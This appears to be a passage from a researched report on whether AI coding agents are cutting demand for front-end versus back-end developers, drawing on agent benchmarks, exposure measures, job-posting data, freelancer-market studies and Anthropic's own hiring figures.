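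*FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 101 website requests, with 647 front-end tests, 604 back-end tests and 389 database tests. Its own agent system, running the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, passed 64.7% of the front-end tests, 77.8% of the back-end tests and 77.9% of the database tests. The best earlier system had scored higher on the front end (about 56%) than on the back end (about 40%). That order reversed when the researchers changed the system around the model, partly by adding a tool that let the agent send requests to its own server and read the replies. The scoring also put the front end at a disadvantage, because a page that worked on screen earned no credit if the database records behind it were wrong. The reversal suggests that whether agents do better on the front end or the back end depends heavily on their tools, although Qwen3-Coder is well behind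 the best models available in late 2026.

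## What hiring, employment and freelance data show

By late 2026, several studies had found signs that AI was reducing hiring for software jobs, but very few separated front-end developers from other developers, so most could not directly test Anthropic's forecast that interface jobs might face disruption earlier. Official US statistics have no category for front-end developers. The closest category is web developers, many of whom also write server code.

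### How exposed web developers are

Two Anthropic economists built a measure called observed exposure to show how much of each occupation's work people already use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, started with O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. They scored each task in three steps:

1. They checked whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes, alone or with extra software. For this they used ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023.
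2. They checked whether the task appeared often enough in work-related Claude use. If it didn't, it scored zero.
3. They gave full weight to fully automated use and half weight to augmentation.

An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. In simplified form:

$$\text{observed exposure} = \sum_{\text{tasks}} (\text{share of working time}) \times (\text{task score})$$

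Suppose a developer spends 40% of the week writing page code, which people fully automate with Claude, 20% adjusting designs, for which they use Claude as a collaborator, and 40% in client meetings, for which they don't use Claude. The job would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 50%.

Computer programmers had the highest coverage score, at 75%. A task counts as covered once enough people bring it to Claude, even if most programmers still do it themselves, so the score doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of their work.

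The website dearhueman lists the ten most exposed occupations, and web developers are not among them. Computer user support specialists are tenth, with 47%, so web developers scored no higher than that. Software developers, a broad occupation that includes much back-end work, are not in the top ten either, so the list doesn't show which of the two is more exposed.

In the official US classification, computer programmers mainly write code to other people's specifications. Their high score fits the evidence from Claude Code that carrying out someone else's plan is more exposed than deciding what to build. That difference may matter more than whether the code runs in a browser or on a server.

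Observed exposure is also a poor independent check on the April 2025 forecast, since both rely on records of what people do with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory did compare their scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth for each occupation from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. At that rate, the gap between programmers at 75% and an occupation at 47% would correspond to only about 1.7 points of growth over the decade. The projections are themselves uncertain, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past government forecasts added little to what one could predict by extending existing trends.

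### Unemployment and young workers

Massenkoff and McCrory then looked for signs that exposed workers were losing their jobs. Using a large US household survey, they compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they could not distinguish the change from zero. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market.

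This test could easily miss heavy job losses among front-end developers, because it can only detect differences of about one percentage point or more. If front-end developers made up 1% of the most exposed group and half of them lost their jobs, unemployment in the group would rise by only half a point.

The economists found weak evidence of a slowdown in hiring. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate that was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, relative to the trend in unexposed occupations. The result was barely statistically significant, and the economists found no such fall among workers over 25. Some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or gone back to study. The first version of the chart had the labels for the two groups swapped, which Anthropic corrected three days after publication,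 according to TechInformed.

Other researchers have found a larger effect on young workers. In 2025, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6–16%, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they put employment of young people in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

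These studies group people by how exposed their occupations are to AI, so a fall in employment could come from front-end work, back-end work or customer service. In the 2025 study, young people's employment was steadier in occupations where AI mostly augments workers, as the newsletter readysaltedcode points out. If front-end work still often involves Task Iteration, a form of augmentation, as it did in early chats, this would suggest that front-end jobs are somewhat safer than back-end jobs.

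Part of the fall in junior hiring came too early for coding agents to have caused it. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) found that the largest technology companies were hiring 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023 and over 50% fewer than in 2019. These figures imply that at least two thirds of the fall since 2019 had happened by 2023, before Claude Code existed. According to Dataconomy, SignalFire considered the end of cheap borrowing a major cause, because companies had hired too many people between 2020 and 2022 and then cut back. Those cutbacks, AI, or both may explain why a front-end developer struggled to find a first job in 2025.

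### Job postings for front-end engineers

Job advertisements give the most direct support for Anthropic's forecast. An analysis on the website Bloomberry covered nearly 180 million postings worldwide from January 2023 to October 2025. It found that in 2025, postings for front-end engineers fell more than those for any other software engineering job.

The author listed 650 standard job titles. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, matched millions of randomly chosen postings to these titles. The author used their answers to train a model that classified all the postings. The postings came directly from employers' websites, so there were few duplicates. The author compared the first ten months of 2025 with the previous year.

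Postings of all kinds fell by 8%. Most software engineering titles grew or stayed close to that average, so front-end engineers did unusually badly for their field. The author suspected that Replit, Lovable and Bolt.new, which let people make apps by describing them, had reduced demand for simpler front-end work, but doubted that AI was replacing people who build sophisticated interfaces. This is close to what Anthropic predicted about simple apps. But the author guessed at the cause from the timing, and described front-end work as only "a tad more commoditized".

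Job postings are also an imperfect measure of jobs, because companies sometimes advertise positions they don't intend to fill. The author argued that this matters little when comparing growth between titles, which is reasonable unless the practice grew more for some titles than for others. The data came from Revealera, which supplies job-posting data to financial firms. Striking results are good publicity for a data supplier, but Revealera has no obvious reason to prefer bad news about front-end engineers in particular.

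The general slump in technology hiring could explain why front-end postings fell more than the rest only if it affected front-end work more, for example because companies short of money postponed redesigning their websites but still needed people to keep their servers running. Investment in AI may also have increased demand for other kinds of engineer. Postings for machine learning engineers rose by 40% in 2025, after a 78% rise in 2024, and demand for data centre engineers also grew. Companies investing in AI need people to manage data and servers, so back-end jobs could have done relatively well even if AI had replaced no front-end developers.

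Older website builders such as Wix are a less convincing explanation for a decline in 2025. They had been taking work on simple sites away from developers for years, so their effect should have been gradual.

Some front-end jobs may have been retitled as full-stack jobs, which cover both the front end and the back end. If a company advertised two front-end and two back-end jobs in 2024, then four full-stack jobs in 2025, its front-end and back-end postings would both fall to zero, although it still wanted four developers. Such mergers would reduce front-end postings more than back-end postings only if back-end developers were taking on interface work more often than front-end developers were taking on server work.

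Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in August 2025. It found that engineers were becoming more full-stack, with some back-end engineers using Claude to build user interfaces. Anthropic's engineers have unusually good access to AI tools and strong encouragement to use them, but if this shift is common elsewhere, AI could reduce demand for front-end specialists even though professional developers would still do the work. Front-end developers can also use AI to write server code, which could further weaken the boundary between the two roles.

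### Competition among freelancers

Freelancers may feel the effects of AI earlier than employees, because a client can stop hiring them without making anyone redundant. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026 on Upwork, an online marketplace for short contracts.

Siddiq and Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win per quarter. The model used the freelancer's hourly rate and three kinds of information about ability: how they describe themselves, their education and experience, and their record on the platform. The researchers calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions, then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories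 with more and less exposure to AI.

In the most exposed categories, information about ability became about 7.8% less important than in a category with no exposure, while price became about 1.1% more important. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and freelancers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage. The effects were largest near the end of the period, so the market may still be changing.

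For a web developer in an exposed category, this would mean that ten years of experience and excellent reviews no longer win as much extra work, while a cheaper competitor wins more. That would be a form of disruption even if clients ordered as many websites as before. But the data compare more and less exposed categories and don't separate front-end from back-end work. The exposure ratings cover what a language model can speed up without extra tools, which includes much server code as well as web pages.

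The sample may also leave out some of the people AI affected most. It includes only freelancers who were active in 2022 and still had visible profiles in March 2026, so it excludes anyone who closed their account in between. Earlier studies that Siddiq and Zhang review did find lower demand, not just tougher competition. Hui and colleagues (2024) found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and income, with larger losses among top workers. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT reduced the number of jobs clients posted in categories prone to automation.

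### Junior hiring at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company, which uses coding agents very heavily, was giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior people. Junior people made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

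The number of junior technical staff at Anthropic almost certainly rose even though their share fell, because the company tripled in size within a year. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce. For every 100 employees at the start, Anthropic would have had about 61 technical staff, 13 of them junior. After tripling to 300, it would have had about 168 technical staff, 24 of them junior. These counts are rough because the periods behind the figures don't match exactly. The number of juniors hired would have stayed the same if total technical hiring had tripled, and fallen if it had grown by less.

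AI seems to explain part of the shift. In an April 2026 survey, about a fifth of Anthropic's software engineering managers and a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company attributed the falling share of technical staff partly to coding tools that let other employees build software themselves, and partly to the normal growth of its business departments.

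The effect was especially clear for performance engineers, rather than front-end developers, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. Performance engineers make software run faster or use less computing power, and at an AI company they presumably spend far more time on models and servers than on interfaces. One interviewee said the change had transformed the team's hiring needs almost overnight. This counts against the idea that work further from the interface is safer because it is technically harder. It is weak evidence about ordinary companies, though, because Anthropic probably never employed many people to make simple websites.

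Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes how outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing in the *Guardian*. The newspaper wrote that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. Anthropic would benefit if investors believed that its product can do the work of junior engineers. This is a reason to be cautious about how much of the change Anthropic attributes to AI, though not to doubt the hiring figures themselves.

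### Fewer hires at Anthropic's customers

Companies that buy Claude also described slower hiring rather than widespread layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

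*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many companies also cut back on contractors, especially those abroad. If simple web projects often go to agencies and freelancers, studies of employees could miss much of the disruption that Anthropic forecast. However, the interviews don't establish that companies have cut back on front-end contractors in particular. The two-thirds figure is also not an estimate for the whole economy, because the researchers chose the companies for variety and all of them were paying Anthropic customers.

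Data work, like front-end development, can be vulnerable. In one example from the interviews, a company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to run the database queries that the analysts would have written in SQL.

Employees in sales, finance and operations at the companies also used coding agents to build tools that would once have needed a developer, which fits the earlier finding that people outside software can often succeed with Claude Code. Of the around 100 examples of AI-built software that the researchers could categorise, about 80% automated tasks that people had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20% replaced existing software. Many of the tools may therefore be ones that the companies would never have paid a developer to build.
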